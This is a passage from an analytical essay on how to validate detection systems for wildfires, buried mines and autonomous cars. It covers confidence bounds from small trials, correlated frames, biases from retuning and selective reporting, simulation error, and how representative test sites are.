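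In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a stage that can lead to a recall. By then it was also examining Tesla's runtime check, which is supposed to detect when camera visibility is poor. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the check gave no warning or gave one only just before impact.

The case supports monitoring, since the problem came to light through crash reports that US rules require manufacturers to file. There is no comparable national rule for fires that a camera network misses. But the case also counts against relying on the other safeguards. Tesla's manuals warned about poor visibility, yet drivers could still use the system in it. A written limit like this protects people only if the system or its operators enforce it. Having a person in charge did not prevent the crashes either.

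### Alarm fatigue

At Cal Fire, trained staff review every alert, according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *AI Cameras Catch Fires Early*. Their corrections are also used to train the AI, an ALERTCalifornia official told CBS News.

Staff can still have many alarms to review. The early smoke classifier tested on California cameras in 2019 raised 0.66 false alarms per camera per day, according to Fernandes and colleagues. On 1,240 cameras, that would be about 820 a day. If these were spread evenly over 21 command centres, each centre would get one every 37 minutes. This is manageable on a quiet shift, but fog could trigger dozens at once. Patrick Roberts of the research organisation RAND told Pineda and Peterson that false alarms can take up a lot of time and attention.

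People also miss targets more often when they are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff search luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Checking a box that the detector has marked is easier than searching a whole image, so the effect may be smaller for people who review alarms.

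Supporters of human confirmation reply that a team can measure and manage reviewers' attention. Software can occasionally insert a recorded image of real smoke into the queue, as airport scanners do with images of weapons, and log whether the reviewer accepts it. It has to reveal the test before anyone sends a fire engine. If reviewers start to reject real smoke, the team can add staff, merge repeated alarms or raise the threshold on the cameras with the most false alarms. A new threshold changes the detector, so the team should check stored footage for fires it would now miss.

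### Hazards that nobody flagged

Human confirmation can remove false alarms, but it cannot recover a hazard the detector never flagged. If a detector finds 80% of fires and reviewers accept 95% of its correct alarms, the combined recall falls to 76%.

The best safeguard against missed hazards is to keep another way of finding them and never treat the lack of an alarm as proof of safety. A fire agency can act on camera alarms while it continues to take calls and fly patrols. A demining team can use a drone's detections to decide where to start, then search the rest of the suspected area to the same standard as before. The detector then saves time when it works, and its misses leave the team no worse off, as long as nobody relaxes the older search because the drone found nothing. Managers will be tempted to relax it, since much of the possible saving comes from searching less ground.

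Keeping a second method also lets operators estimate how many fires both methods missed. Suppose callers report 40 fires within view of the cameras, the detector finds 51, and 34 appear on both lists. If the two methods work independently, the detector's recall is about 34/40, or 85%, and the total number of fires is about 51 / 0.85 = 60. The two lists together contain 57 different fires, so both methods missed about three. The true number is probably higher if the fires that callers miss, such as small ones at night, are also hard for the cameras to detect. But it could be lower if the cameras do best in remote places where few people call.

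Whenever someone else reports a fire first, the team can also check the stored frames to see whether the smoke was visible and what score the detector gave it. This takes minutes per fire and creates a record of misses, which ordinary operation does not produce.

Even with these measures, restricted use can leave an agency without its detector on the days when a fire does the most damage. Those days often bring the conditions with the weakest evidence, such as violent wind, thick haze and heavy smoke. Pineda and Peterson report that detection cameras are of little use when hurricane-force winds drive a fire, as in Los Angeles in 2025. An agency that follows its own limits would turn to other methods on such days, and it needs enough trained people to run them at short notice.

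## How many trials a reliability claim needs

Supporters of live trials and supporters of restricted use disagree about how much a few outdoor tests can establish. Part of the answer is arithmetic, which applies even if the trial conditions exactly match the conditions of use.

### Trials without a failure

Suppose a system finds each test fire with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of finding all n fires is pⁿ. After a perfect record, the one-sided 95% lower bound on p is the value at which that record would have had only a 5% chance:

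pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

If a system detects three fires out of three, the 95% lower confidence bound on its detection rate is 0.37. A system that misses 63% of fires would still detect all three in about one such trial out of twenty. Each team at the XPRIZE finals faced at most three fires, so none could have demonstrated a higher bound.

To plan a trial, testers can instead solve for the number of fires, n. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study of self-driving cars, gives the formula n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), where R is the reliability to be shown and C is the confidence.

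| Trials, all successful | Success rate shown with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

A detector that found all 143 items in the Oklahoma test field would therefore have shown a recall of at least about 98%. The minimum would be much lower for any single type of mine. If the detector found all ten mines of one type, it would be only 74%.

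A good system can easily fail such a test. One that finds 97% of fires has only a 17% chance of finding all 59, and one that finds 99% has a 55% chance. Testers can plan to allow one miss, but then they need 93 fires to show 95%. The longer test raises the 99% system's chance of passing to 76%.

### Small trials with failures

When any trials fail, testers usually give a two-sided interval. The lower end of an exact 95% interval is the success rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of a result at least as good as the one observed. The upper end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of a result at least as bad. For one success in three trials, the interval runs from 0.8% to 91%. For no successes in two trials, it runs from 0% to 84%.

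Anduril's two misses at Nenana are thus compatible with a system that almost never finds a fire and with one that finds four in five. Small trials are equally poor evidence for ranking teams. Suppose one team finds three fires out of three and another finds one out of three. If the two systems were equally good and found four of the six fires between them, the first team would still find all three of its fires 20% of the time.

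A few trials can, however, refute a strong claim. If a company's claim that its system finds 99.9% of fires were true, the chance of at least one miss in three trials would be 0.3%, so a single miss is good evidence that the claim is wrong. Three successes would provide almost no support for the claim.

### False alarms

False alarms have no fixed number of trials, so testers count them over a period of use. If they occur at random at an average rate λ, the chance of none in T camera-days is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of

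λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that ISO 21448 uses the same rule to set how far a car must drive without braking unnecessarily.

If thirty cameras run for ten days without a false alarm, the 300 camera-days of data put the 95% upper confidence bound on the false alarm rate at 0.01 per camera per day. At that rate, 1,240 cameras could still produce about 12 false alarms a day. One false alarm in the same trial would raise the bound to about 0.016 per camera per day.

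Low false alarm rates are much easier to test than high recall, because smoke-free images are plentiful. To keep false alarms to ten a day, ALERTCalifornia would need a rate of about one in 700,000 images, as calculated in an earlier section. Showing this takes 2.1 million smoke-free images without an alarm, and the network collects that many in about seven hours. But the formula assumes that each image is an independent test, and images from the same seven hours may all show the same weather.

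### Many frames from few fires

Frames of one fire share its smoke, background and light, so a detector that misses one frame will probably miss the next. Let ρ be the correlation between the results on two frames of the same fire. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the detector always gets all of a fire's frames right or all of them wrong. With m frames per fire, the variance of the measured recall is larger than it would be for independent frames by a factor called the design effect:

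design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, includes the second term because each frame's result is correlated with those of the m − 1 other frames from the same fire. For 17 fires with 50 frames each and a correlation ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 25.5, so the 850 frames give about as much information as 33 independent ones. If the measured recall is 80%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, compared with less than 3 if all 850 frames were independent.

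Labelling more frames from each fire adds little. A thousand frames per fire would raise the effective sample size only from 33 to 34, and five per fire would give 28. A team with a limited labelling budget should therefore label a few frames from many fires. In AI4Fire, Zhao and colleagues accounted for the correlation between frames of the same fire by resampling whole fires, and widened their intervals by another 11.5% because they had only 17 fires. Testers can also count each fire once, as found or missed. Finding all 17 shows a recall of at least 84%.

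False alarms cluster too. Suppose a detector raises a false alarm on every foggy frame and fog covers the hills on one day in ten. In a test on a single clear day, it could process 1,440 frames without a false alarm. The formula would put the upper bound on its false alarm rate at 0.2% of frames, although the true rate is 10%.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, a study by Salako and Zhao (2022) of a nuclear plant's protection system, concludes that assuming that tests are independent can make such assessments "extremely optimistic". *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that the effect of this assumption can be negligible or far too large to ignore.

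Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated the lowest confidence that an assessor could justify in a failure rate below 1%, given some doubt about whether the trials are independent. As the system ran without failures, this confidence rose at first and then fell towards zero. A very long failure-free record can result from either a reliable system or a long run of easy conditions. Camera-days spread over many separate spells of weather are therefore better evidence than the same number in one dry month.

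### Retuning, early stopping and the best run

All these bounds apply to one fixed system in a test planned beforehand. Suppose a detector misses the 30th fire, the team lowers its threshold, and the new version finds the next 29. Only those 29 successes count for the new version, and they support a claim of 90%. A claim of 95% would require 59.

The earlier fires still have some value as evidence, but how much depends on what the change did. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a system. Before relying on the old record, a team needs good reason to think that the repair did no harm. If the change only lowered the detection threshold, recall on those fires cannot have fallen, since every fire that scored above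 the old threshold also scores above the new one, but false alarms may have increased. After retraining, the old records of both recall and false alarms are in doubt.

Choosing the version that scores best in testing also inflates the measured detection rate. Suppose a team has twenty versions that each find 80% of fires, and tests each on a different 50 fires. By luck alone, the best score will be about 90% on average. The team can correct this by testing the chosen version on new fires.

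A team can also mislead itself by deciding when to stop a test based on the results so far. A system that truly finds 95% of fires has just under a 5% chance of passing the 59-fire test, which is meant to show a detection rate above 95%. If the team responds to a single miss by extending the test to 93 fires and allowing one miss in total, the chance of passing rises to 7.5%. Betschinske and colleagues note that the ISO rule forbids extensions for this reason. Sequential tests allow repeated checks without this bias because they fix in advance when to stop and how to count failures.

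Stopping after a good streak exaggerates reliability more. A system that finds 70% of fires has a 17% chance of finding the first five. If the team can light up to twenty fires and stop once the system has found five in a row, the chance of getting that streak is 73%. Publishing only the best demonstration also exaggerates reliability. A system that finds half of all fires has a 49% chance of at least one perfect score in five demonstrations of three fires each. A buyer who sees one perfect video therefore needs to know how many other attempts the company made.

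### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

The number of trials needed grows in proportion to how rare failures must be, and for some systems it is too large to run. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered flight software with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. One copy of that software would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

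Repairing the software as testing exposes faults does not avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the failure rates of a real program as its developers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves reliability less. In one command-and-control system, total test time grew twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

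They also give a rule of thumb for someone who starts with no opinion about a system. If it has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without one. A tester who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only a thousand, has to be close to that level of confidence before testing starts.

Kalra and Paddock applied the argument to cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars driving day and night about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same 100 cars. Crashes and injuries are far more common than deaths, so a few million miles without a crash or injury could show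 that their rates are acceptable.

Most claims about smoke detectors are more like claims about crash rates than death rates, because the failures are common enough to measure with relatively few trials. Nagaraja and colleagues' best detector found 110 of 144 fires without first raising a false alarm, or 76%, with a margin of error of about 7 points. That is precise enough to show that the detector misses many fires. The classic argument that testing would take too long applies when a rare failure could kill someone. If a firefighting drone may injure a bystander no more than once in 100,000 flight hours, testers need 300,000 hours without an injury to show that it meets that limit. Showing that a drone misses at most one mine in 10,000 takes about 30,000 mines without a miss.

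### Counting earlier evidence

Bayesian methods reduce the number of new trials by adding what assessors already know. The simplest version treats every recall from 0 to 1 as equally likely before testing. After n successes without a failure, the probability that recall exceeds R is 1 − Rⁿ⁺¹. Showing 95% recall then takes 58 trials instead of 59, because a prior with so little information saves almost nothing. If the detector has already found 40 fires out of 40 elsewhere and the team counts them in full, it needs only 18 more. If the team counts each earlier fire as half a trial, it needs 38. The saving depends on that weight, and the new trials are too few to check whether the weight is right.

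Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, offer a more cautious method. Their example is a self-driving car that has driven in a city in winter and must now drive there in summer. The assessor is 80% confident that its failure probability is at most one in 10,000 in each season, and 90% confident that this probability is no higher in summer than in winter. The method covers every prior distribution that fits these beliefs and gives the lowest resulting confidence that the summer failure probability is below one in 1,000.

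After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, that confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, and further winter driving adds little. The winter record is useful because it replaces about 120 summer scenarios, but most of the confidence was there at the start. The formula for perfect records would give only 18% confidence in the same claim from 200 successes alone.

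The belief that summer is no worse also needs evidence. In the example, the evidence is that difficult conditions make up 9% of summer scenarios and 14% of winter ones. A fire agency could make a similar argument for moving a detector from a foggy season to a clear one. That argument would be much harder to make for unfamiliar terrain, because the team does not yet know which conditions there are difficult for the detector.

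Failures also affect a cautious assessment more than a simple count suggests, and the type of failure matters. Salako and Muhammad studied an alarm system that makes one error after an assessor has reached 95% confidence that it meets its target. If the records do not show whether the error was a miss or a false alarm, a moderate number of further successes appears to restore that confidence. If the records do show the type, the same assessor may need about a thousand times as many successes, or may never regain that confidence. The assessor might have thought that a good system almost never makes that kind of error, in which case one example is strong evidence that the system is bad. Hazard-detection teams should therefore record misses and false alarms separately, even when a contract sets only a combined error rate.

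### Concentrating tests on hard cases

Testers can also reduce the number of trials they need by running a larger share of them in conditions where failures are likely. They then have to reweight the results to match ordinary use, as in the earlier haze example.

Suppose a team lights 50 fires in haze and its detector finds 30, then lights 50 in clear air and the detector finds 48. The raw recall is 78%, but weighting the results by the share of real fires that occur in haze gives 92% if that share is 10% and 82% if it is 40%. A team that does not know that share should report recall separately for haze and clear air.

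Testing hard cases is also not always the quickest way to find a fault. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) compares random tests with tests divided among categories of conditions, and shows that either can be better. For example, a fault might cause failure in 1% of all uses, but only in one category out of ten. A hundred random tests have a 63% chance of revealing it. Dividing those tests equally puts ten in each category. If the affected category makes up 2% of use, half the cases in it fail, and its ten tests are almost certain to reveal the fault. If the category makes up 50% of use, only 2% of its cases fail, and the ten tests have an 18% chance. Equal division therefore works better than random testing when a fault is concentrated in rare conditions, and worse when it is spread thinly through common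 ones.

Testers can also split a rare failure into two more frequent events. Suppose they show, with 97.5% confidence in each figure, that a drone makes at most two false fire detections per 100 flight hours and that its confirmation step accepts at most 2% of them. They can then say with at least 95% confidence that the drone responds to at most four false fires per 10,000 hours. Showing this directly would take 7,500 flight hours without a response to a false fire. The calculation is valid only if the false detections used to test the confirmation step resemble those that occur in flight.

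### Simulated trials

Simulation can supply thousands of fires for the cost of computing time, but its results contain an error that more runs do not remove. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues divide the difference between a simulated and a measured failure rate into three parts:

difference = simulated sampling error + simulator bias + real sampling error

More simulated runs reduce only the first part. In their worked example, a car has 17 near-misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The team requires 95% confidence that the two rates agree within 2 percentage points, but the data support only 83% confidence. Doubling the simulated runs raises this to 91%. An improved simulator, with 58 near-misses in 2,000 runs, meets the requirement.

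The team then runs 50,000 scenarios on the improved simulator and gets an interval of 2.7% to 3.0%. This is much narrower than the interval from the real data, which runs from about 1.8% to 5.0%, but it describes the simulator, and the evidence that it also describes the car still comes from 500 real scenarios.

The check is weakest when failures are rare, which is when simulation would save the most. If a drone has no failures in 100 real flights, a simulator that also produces none will appear to agree with reality, even if it leaves out the conditions that cause failures. Trust in the simulator then has to come from separate tests of its physics. The disagreement about wet soil described earlier shows why simulations of buried mines need such tests.

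Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce road testing, including Bayesian statistics, sequential tests, difficult routes and simulation. They concluded that none could fully replace driving on real roads, though they describe their ratings as subjective. They rated sequential testing as ready to use and simulated road testing as not ready. Simulation also requires detailed knowledge of the system's internals. A fire agency that buys a detector usually lacks that knowledge, but it can still set a stopping rule and insist on seeing every run.

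## Whether a trial site represents the places of use

Running more trials makes a result more precise, but only for conditions like those of the trial. A team that lights a thousand test fires on clear, calm days will know its detector's recall on such days almost exactly, but can't tell from those fires what the recall would be in a gale. To apply the result elsewhere, the team has to work out how conditions differ there and correct for the difference.

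### Reweighting by conditions

The simplest correction is the reweighting from earlier sections. For recall, the general formula is:

recall at the place of use = sum over all conditions of (share of hazards in the condition × recall in the condition)

Suppose a smoke detector has a recall of 0.95 in clear, calm air and 0.60 in haze or wind.

| | Fires in clear, calm air | Fires in haze or wind | Fires in a condition never tested | Overall recall |
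|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial site | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.88 |
| First place of use | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0.74 |
| Second place of use | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.585 to 0.785 |

At the second place of use, the tested conditions contribute 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.60, or 0.585. The untested condition, which might be falling snow, adds between 0 and 0.20, because the detector could miss every fire in it or find them all. The total therefore lies between 0.585 and 0.785. The width of this range equals the untested share, so further trials in clear air or haze cannot narrow it. Assuming that snow is no worse than haze would raise the lower end to 0.705, but nothing in the trial supports that assumption.

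Recall in each condition has to be weighted by the share of fires that start in that condition, not by its share of the hours in a year. If haze or wind covers 10% of the hours but 30% of fires start in it, weighting by hours gives a recall of 0.915, when the true figure is 0.845. False-alarm rates have to be weighted by each condition's share of the images that the cameras record.

Reweighting also magnifies the uncertainty from conditions that the trial barely covered. Suppose the trial had 50 fires, and the detector found 38 of 40 in clear air and 6 of 10 in haze or wind. The margin of error is about 8 percentage points on the trial's own recall of 0.88, but about 18 points on the reweighted recall of 0.74, because the ten fires in haze or wind now have most of the weight.

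The method makes two assumptions: that the listed conditions capture everything that affects recall, and that the trial tested each of them. The first could easily fail for the category "haze or wind". If recall is 0.80 in haze and 0.40 in wind, a trial with equal numbers of each gives 0.60 for the category. At a windy place with no haze, the estimate of 0.74 should then be 0.62. Splitting the category fixes this error but adds conditions to test, which makes the second assumption harder to meet.

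A team can check its list of factors that affect recall by testing at several sites. If recall in clear, calm air is 0.95 at one site and 0.70 at another, and chance cannot explain the gap, the list is missing a factor that matters. The number of sites limits what the team can claim, however many trials it ran at each. If five test sites and a new site are picked at random from the same set of places, there is a one-in-six chance that the new site will be worse than all five. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 19 test sites.

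### How trials differ from use

Agencies usually permit test burns only in weather that makes an escape unlikely. This excludes strong wind and very dry vegetation, the conditions in which an undetected fire does the most harm. Evaluators should record these conditions as never tested, however long the burn season lasts.

Test fires can also differ from real ones. Testers prefer to burn a standard load of fuel so that every team faces the same task. The University of Maryland team, for example, demonstrated its system on wooden pallets. Dry wood burns with a bright flame and fairly little smoke, while damp leaves can smoulder for an hour with thick smoke and hardly any flame. A thermal camera may therefore perform better on pallets than on a real early fire, and a smoke camera may perform worse.

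Crews also need to bring fuel, water and a fire engine, so they choose ground near a road. Few trials take place on steep slopes or in roadless valleys, where a camera's view is poorest and an early alarm would be most useful because nobody is nearby to report a fire.

People and equipment at a trial site can reveal where the hazards are. For example, a mine plot may have pegs, string and footprints around each target, and a detector trained there could learn to find the pegs. Testers can check for this by marking out some cells and burying nothing in them. In *Proof*, a study of buried cluster munitions in Iraq, Fardoulis, Depreytere and Guthrie (2022) also dug and refilled an empty hole to see whether disturbed ground alone produced a thermal signal. In hard ground, they placed a large stone on the surface for comparison.

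Mines in a test plot are usually new, inert and recently buried. After thirty years, sunlight has faded the paint on exposed mines, plants have grown over others, and the soil has settled. Evidence from Chad suggests that old mines are not always harder to detect in thermal images than new ones.

### The argument for real minefield data

*Time to Stem Lightweight Approaches and Focus on Real Minefield Data?* (Fardoulis and Depreytere, 2020), an editorial in the Journal of Conventional Weapons Destruction, argues against relying on small test plots. It reviews 53 articles on finding buried mines with thermal cameras. Only one project had progressed to what it calls a static field trial. That project recorded thermal images at a real minefield in Cyprus in 2005, using a crane and a United Nations minivan full of computers.

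They count a test as a field trial only if the mines are factory-made, with their explosive intact and detonators removed, and the site is within 100 kilometres of actual minefields, so that soil and weather match. They call any other outdoor site an "outdoor laboratory", which would include the Kansas plot and the Oklahoma test field described earlier. They rate outdoor laboratories low for realistic weather and ground, and static field trials high for both. They reverse the ratings for movement, because a camera on a mast beside a minefield does not test a drone in flight.

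They argue convincingly that a test plot in the wrong climate cannot show that a method works in a desert. They also point out that a detector trained without real mine signatures may learn the wrong ones. But both men had just run a drone project in desert minefields, so they were arguing for the kind of evidence they had collected themselves.

The 100-kilometre rule is also only a rough substitute for similar ground. Fardoulis's later Iraq study had one plot in soft sand and another in hard, compacted ground about 10 kilometres away. A test 1,000 kilometres away in matching sand and weather could represent the first plot better than a test at the second plot. The Iraq targets contained no explosive either, so even this study did not fully meet the definition.

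### Twenty-seven mines in one image

*PROOF*, by Fardoulis, Depreytere and colleagues, describes the Chad project in the same issue of the journal. The team flew thermal cameras over ten minefield locations in the Sahara in October 2019 and March 2020, and counted more than 2,500 mines across all the flights. One image from a height of 35 metres shows thermal anomalies, patches warmer or cooler than the sand around them, from 27 mines buried some thirty years earlier. Thirteen are anti-tank mines and 14 are smaller anti-personnel mines.

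Nobody dug up these mines to confirm them. The team started from rows where erosion had exposed mines, then followed each row to where sand still covered it. The anomalies continued at the same spacing and size. Records from earlier clearance work also showed which mines had been found in the area and how far apart they lay.

This is strong evidence that most of the anomalies are mines, but it can't be used to calculate recall. A buried mine that produced no anomaly would leave a gap in the row, which might equally be a place where soldiers laid nothing. A mine outside the pattern would be even harder to confirm. In an image taken from 55 metres, the team could see 24 anti-tank mines and inferred a similar number of anti-personnel mines that were too small to see. Because people read the images, the study shows that the signal exists, but not that a trained detector can find it.

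The team built a measurement plot inside the minefield perimeter, using mines recovered nearby with their fuzes removed. A camera on a 7-metre mast took one image a minute for more than four days. On a good night, a mine 3 centimetres deep was visible in the thermal image, but one at 5 centimetres was not. At 22:00, the reference mine, 1 centimetre deep, was clear on three calm nights but faint or invisible on two windy ones.

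Fardoulis and colleagues report that mines in the old minefields seemed to produce stronger anomalies than those in the plot. They suggest that decades of settling and a build-up of moisture may explain this. If they are right, tests on a fresh plot underestimate what the camera can find, and a team could reject a method that would have worked. The comparison is only an impression, though, because the researchers did not know how deep the old mines lay.

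The Iraq study placed weathered steel submunitions, the small bombs that a cluster munition scatters, at known depths about 300 metres from an active clearance site. At 6:00 on the first night, anomalies were visible from targets as deep as 2.7 centimetres, but at the same hour on the fourth night they were clear only down to 1.3 centimetres. Air temperature and humidity were similar, but the wind gusts were stronger on the fourth night. A four-night trial can therefore miss much of the weather at a site, even if the site itself is well chosen.

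The two desert studies also show that a result from one site can fail to hold at another. At night, buried mines in Chad, which contain little metal, were cooler than the sand, while steel submunitions in Iraq were warmer. A detector that had learned in Chad to look for cool spots at night could miss every submunition in Iraq. Findings about wind do not transfer reliably either, since the US Army tests described earlier found that wind made little difference to buried objects.

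### Twente and Benkovac

Researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands are developing a drone for use in Lebanon and Syria. In January 2024, they ran an early test on a campus field in freezing weather, according to Nesvarova's *Landmine replicas buried behind Horst*. Metal mines were easier to see than plastic and wooden ones, which had nearly the same temperature as the soil. The project's leader, Alberto Martinetti, said the difference in climate made the test harder to validate.

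One option is to test a simulation in the home country, then run it with soil and sunlight data from the target country. *Humanitarian Demining* (2025), from the Twente project, compares simulated temperatures of buried and half-buried mines with drone measurements to find the best time of day to fly. Agreement in Dutch soil supports the heat equations, but it does not confirm the values someone would have to enter for Lebanese soil, and a small error in soil moisture can shift thermal crossover by hours.

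Simulations also predict a mine's appearance better than that of its surroundings. *Infrared landmine detection and thermal model analysis*, an older study of mines in sandy soil, found fairly good agreement between predicted and measured contrasts, but clutter and reflections of the sky complicated the real images. Recall depends partly on the contrast the model predicts, but false alarms depend mostly on the clutter.

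Replica mines may also not represent real ones. Twente students printed copies of the PFM-1 butterfly mine, filled them with wax in place of explosive, and trained a model on more than 800 thermal images. Their drone found over 90% of the mines in field tests, according to CISR's *University Students Advancing Drone Technology for Mine Action* (2024). A real PFM-1 contains a liquid explosive, so it may warm and cool at a different rate. Placing one real, disarmed mine among the replicas would show whether the difference affects detection.

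The test site at Benkovac in Croatia has the opposite strengths to the Chad flights. In *Vision-Based Remote Sensing Imagery Datasets From Benkovac Landmine Test Site*, Kuru and Ansell (2023) published thermal and multispectral drone images of the site, along with the position, depth and type of every buried object. The site consists of prepared lanes, each 1 metre wide and 30 metres long, although they call it "a real landmine field" in their summary. Only 4 of the 18 objects listed for the first lane are mines or substitutes for mines. The rest are mainly screws, metal fragments and remains of rifle grenades.

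That mixture makes sense because Benkovac was designed for testing metal detectors, which have to tell mines from scrap. The site suits a thermal camera less well. Many of the objects are 10 to 20 centimetres deep, while the Chad camera could not show an anti-personnel mine at 5 centimetres even on a good night. Kuru and Ansell also flew in mid-afternoon under a clear sky, at 25 to 27 °C and only 3.5 metres above the ground. A detector might therefore have failed on these images because of the depth or the time of day, and success would have been little evidence that it works at other times or from greater heights.

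### Cameras judged on the fires that guided their placement

A test can also favour a system because its designers already knew about the test cases. In *Rapid drone-based wildfire detection at a fraction of current prevention spending*, Puech, de Moor and colleagues (2026) simulated a network of 1,400 drones and 200 charging stations in California and checked it against the locations of 3,693 real fires from 2021 to 2024. The simulated drones detected 74% of the fires within one hour and 97.3% within six.

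For comparison, the team calculated how many of the same fires started within range of an ALERTCalifornia camera. They warn that the network's planners chose camera sites partly from records that include fires from 2021 to 2023. Judging the cameras on those fires is like testing a detector on its training images, so the team treats 2024 as the fairest year for the comparison. The drone network had no such advantage because its planning data ended in 2020.

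The warning is sound, but the figures show no sign that the overlap improved the cameras' results. About 48% of the 2021–2023 fires were within 10 kilometres of a camera, compared with 49.8% of the 2024 fires. Within 32 kilometres, the shares were 92.4% and 92.8%. This may be because fires start in much the same areas from year to year.

Perfect detection within range is a more serious assumption. The simulation counts a fire as found as soon as a drone comes within 2.9 kilometres of it, or if it lies within a chosen radius of a camera, even if a ridge blocks the camera's view. The 97.3% therefore reflects almost entirely where drones can fly. If the drones' detectors found only 80% of the fires within reach, the total would be about 78%.

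Puech and colleagues defend the assumption on several grounds. They set the radius well below the range that manufacturers quote. Fires also grow, and drones pass over the same ground repeatedly, so a fire missed once gets another chance. If each pass has a detection probability P and the passes are independent, the chance of finding the fire in m passes is

1 − (1 − P)ᵐ

With P at 0.6, four passes would find 97% of fires if the passes were independent, but passes over the same fire rarely are. If P averages 0.6 because thick canopy hides 40% of fires from every pass, four passes still find only 60%, at least until the hidden fires grow. Repeated passes also do little for the first-hour figure, because an hour leaves less time for a second pass.

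Whether the drone network outperforms the cameras depends on the radii that the researchers chose, since the study assumes that both systems detect perfectly. At a radius of 32 kilometres, the cameras cover 92.8% of the 2024 fires and the drones detect 97.2%. At 50 kilometres, which the study also includes, the cameras cover all of them. The team's claim that the drone network beats even the most generous estimate of camera coverage therefore holds at 32 kilometres but not at 50.

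### The defence of test sites

Supporters of test sites can reply that researchers rarely know where the hazards are in real places of use, so they have nothing to score a detector against. At Benkovac, researchers know the position of every object to within centimetres and can count each miss and false alarm. They could not count either on the flights over live minefields in Chad, although the setting was far more realistic.

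Trials at a test site can also be repeated. After changing a model or a camera, developers can fly the same lanes again and attribute most of the difference in results to the change, as long as the soil and weather are similar. A trial in a minefield cannot be repeated once clearance has removed the targets.

Field trials like those in Chad are also dangerous and expensive. Each campaign there needed at least ten skilled people, who camped among minefields and worked at night. Few university groups could do that, so accepting only such trials as evidence would leave many promising methods untested.

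Comparing products fairly also requires testing them at the same site, as in the earlier comparison of 34 datasets from the Oklahoma field. *A Comparative Evaluation of UAV-Based Remote Sensing and Geophysical Techniques* (2026), a preprint, notes that standardised benchmarks for drone-based mine detection are still scarce. Products may still rank differently in another soil, so a buyer should treat the ranking from a shared site as a shortlist.

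### Designs that combine both

Several designs keep known targets while bringing the test closer to the place of use.

| Design | Are the positions known? | Are the ground and weather local? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared field in another region | Yes | No | Soil, climate and clutter may all differ |
| Plot beside a minefield, as in Chad and Iraq | Yes | Yes | Recently buried targets and only a few days of weather |
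| Flight over a minefield without digging | Only by inference | Yes | No count of missed mines |
| Flight over a minefield just before clearance | Yes, after clearance | Yes | Nobody can repeat it |

The plot beside a minefield is probably the best value for a team that has already chosen a country. The Chad team proposes a standard kit that mine-clearance organisations could use to set up such plots in many regions. Burying the same reference mines at a central test field would make the results comparable. If a detector finds 90 of 100 reference mines at the central field and 70 of 100 at the local plot, the move lowers its detection rate for those mines by about 20 percentage points. The team can then treat the central field's scores for other types of mine with similar caution, though the drop may differ by type.

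Flights over a minefield just before clearance are the best check on whether a trial site is representative, because they include old mines at their real depths. The Chad team wanted to combine its flights with excavation for this reason. *The detection problem* (Evans, Temple and Nelson, 2024) argues more broadly for collecting and analysing operational data systematically, since no single technology can reliably find every concealed device. If clearance teams recorded the depth, type and condition of each mine they removed, researchers could also use the records to choose more realistic targets for their test plots.

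Fire agencies can similarly measure recall with test burns in each condition that is safe to burn in, then reweight the results by each condition's share in weather and fire records from the place of use. To measure recall in wind too strong for any burn permit, they can run the detector on stored footage of wildfires that callers reported on windy days. This sample leaves out fires that nobody reported, but without it, recall in such wind could be anywhere from 0 to 1.
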